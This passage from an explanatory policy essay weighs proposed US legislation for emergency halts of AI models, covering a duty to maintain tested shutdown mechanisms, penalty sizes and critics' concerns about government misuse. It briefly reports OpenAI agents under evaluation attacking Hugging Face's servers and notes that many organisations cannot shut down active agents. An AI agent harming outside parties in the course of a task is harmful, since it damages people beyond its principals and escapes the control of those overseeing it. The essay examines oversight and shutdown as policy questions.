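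A developer that decides when to stop may put its own interests first, and the people it harms may be outside the company. Hugging Face, for example, could defend its own servers but had no power over OpenAI's agents. Perez adds that most current rules let the regulated company judge whether it has crossed the threshold for acting. A government could order a halt when a company knows of a danger and refuses to respond.

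Still, the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence for this power. Officials would have needed to know whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI itself didn't work that out until 20 July, when it was already stopping the evaluations. A government order could have helped only if someone had reported the earlier warnings.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that the government very probably could not use such a power fast enough, and he thinks officials are more likely to misuse it. The Fable order gives some support to both concerns. Access ended nine hours after the phone call, even though the company was cooperative enough and only one product had to be switched off, and the public never saw the evidence.

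Thierer also warns that companies might meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. This could happen, but two of the four documents in the earlier table, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, have no provision for a model already running, so a legal minimum would improve on both.

A needless order to halt a model could do a lot of damage. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing a model overnight could disrupt businesses that have built their work around it. Small firms that depend on a single model would probably suffer most. An order to the developer also may not stop an agent, because Perez found no law in force that covers the servers, chips or power supply it runs on. He wants legislation to include them.

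The bill's penalties may also be too small to matter to the biggest companies. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. That is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company earning $500 million a year from its model, but about 15% of the daily revenue of one earning $50 billion.

The duty to maintain a working stop is easier to defend than the power to order a halt. In Perez's incident data, when an agentic system had no available stop, usually the technology was missing, not the legal authority. A survey by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, found that 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals worked at organisations with no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. A legal duty to maintain a stop would help even if the government never ordered a halt.

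The Fable case suggests that the US government will stop a model whether or not Congress passes a law authorizing it. Anthropic objected to the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. A good law would require the official to write down the danger and choose the narrowest measure that deals with it. The order could take effect immediately but should lapse after perhaps 72 hours unless a court or an independent panel has seen the evidence and extended it. The retailer's refund agent, by contrast, stays off until someone approves a restart. The rules differ because the retailer bears the consequences of its own caution, while a government can shut down a service that millions of other people rely on.
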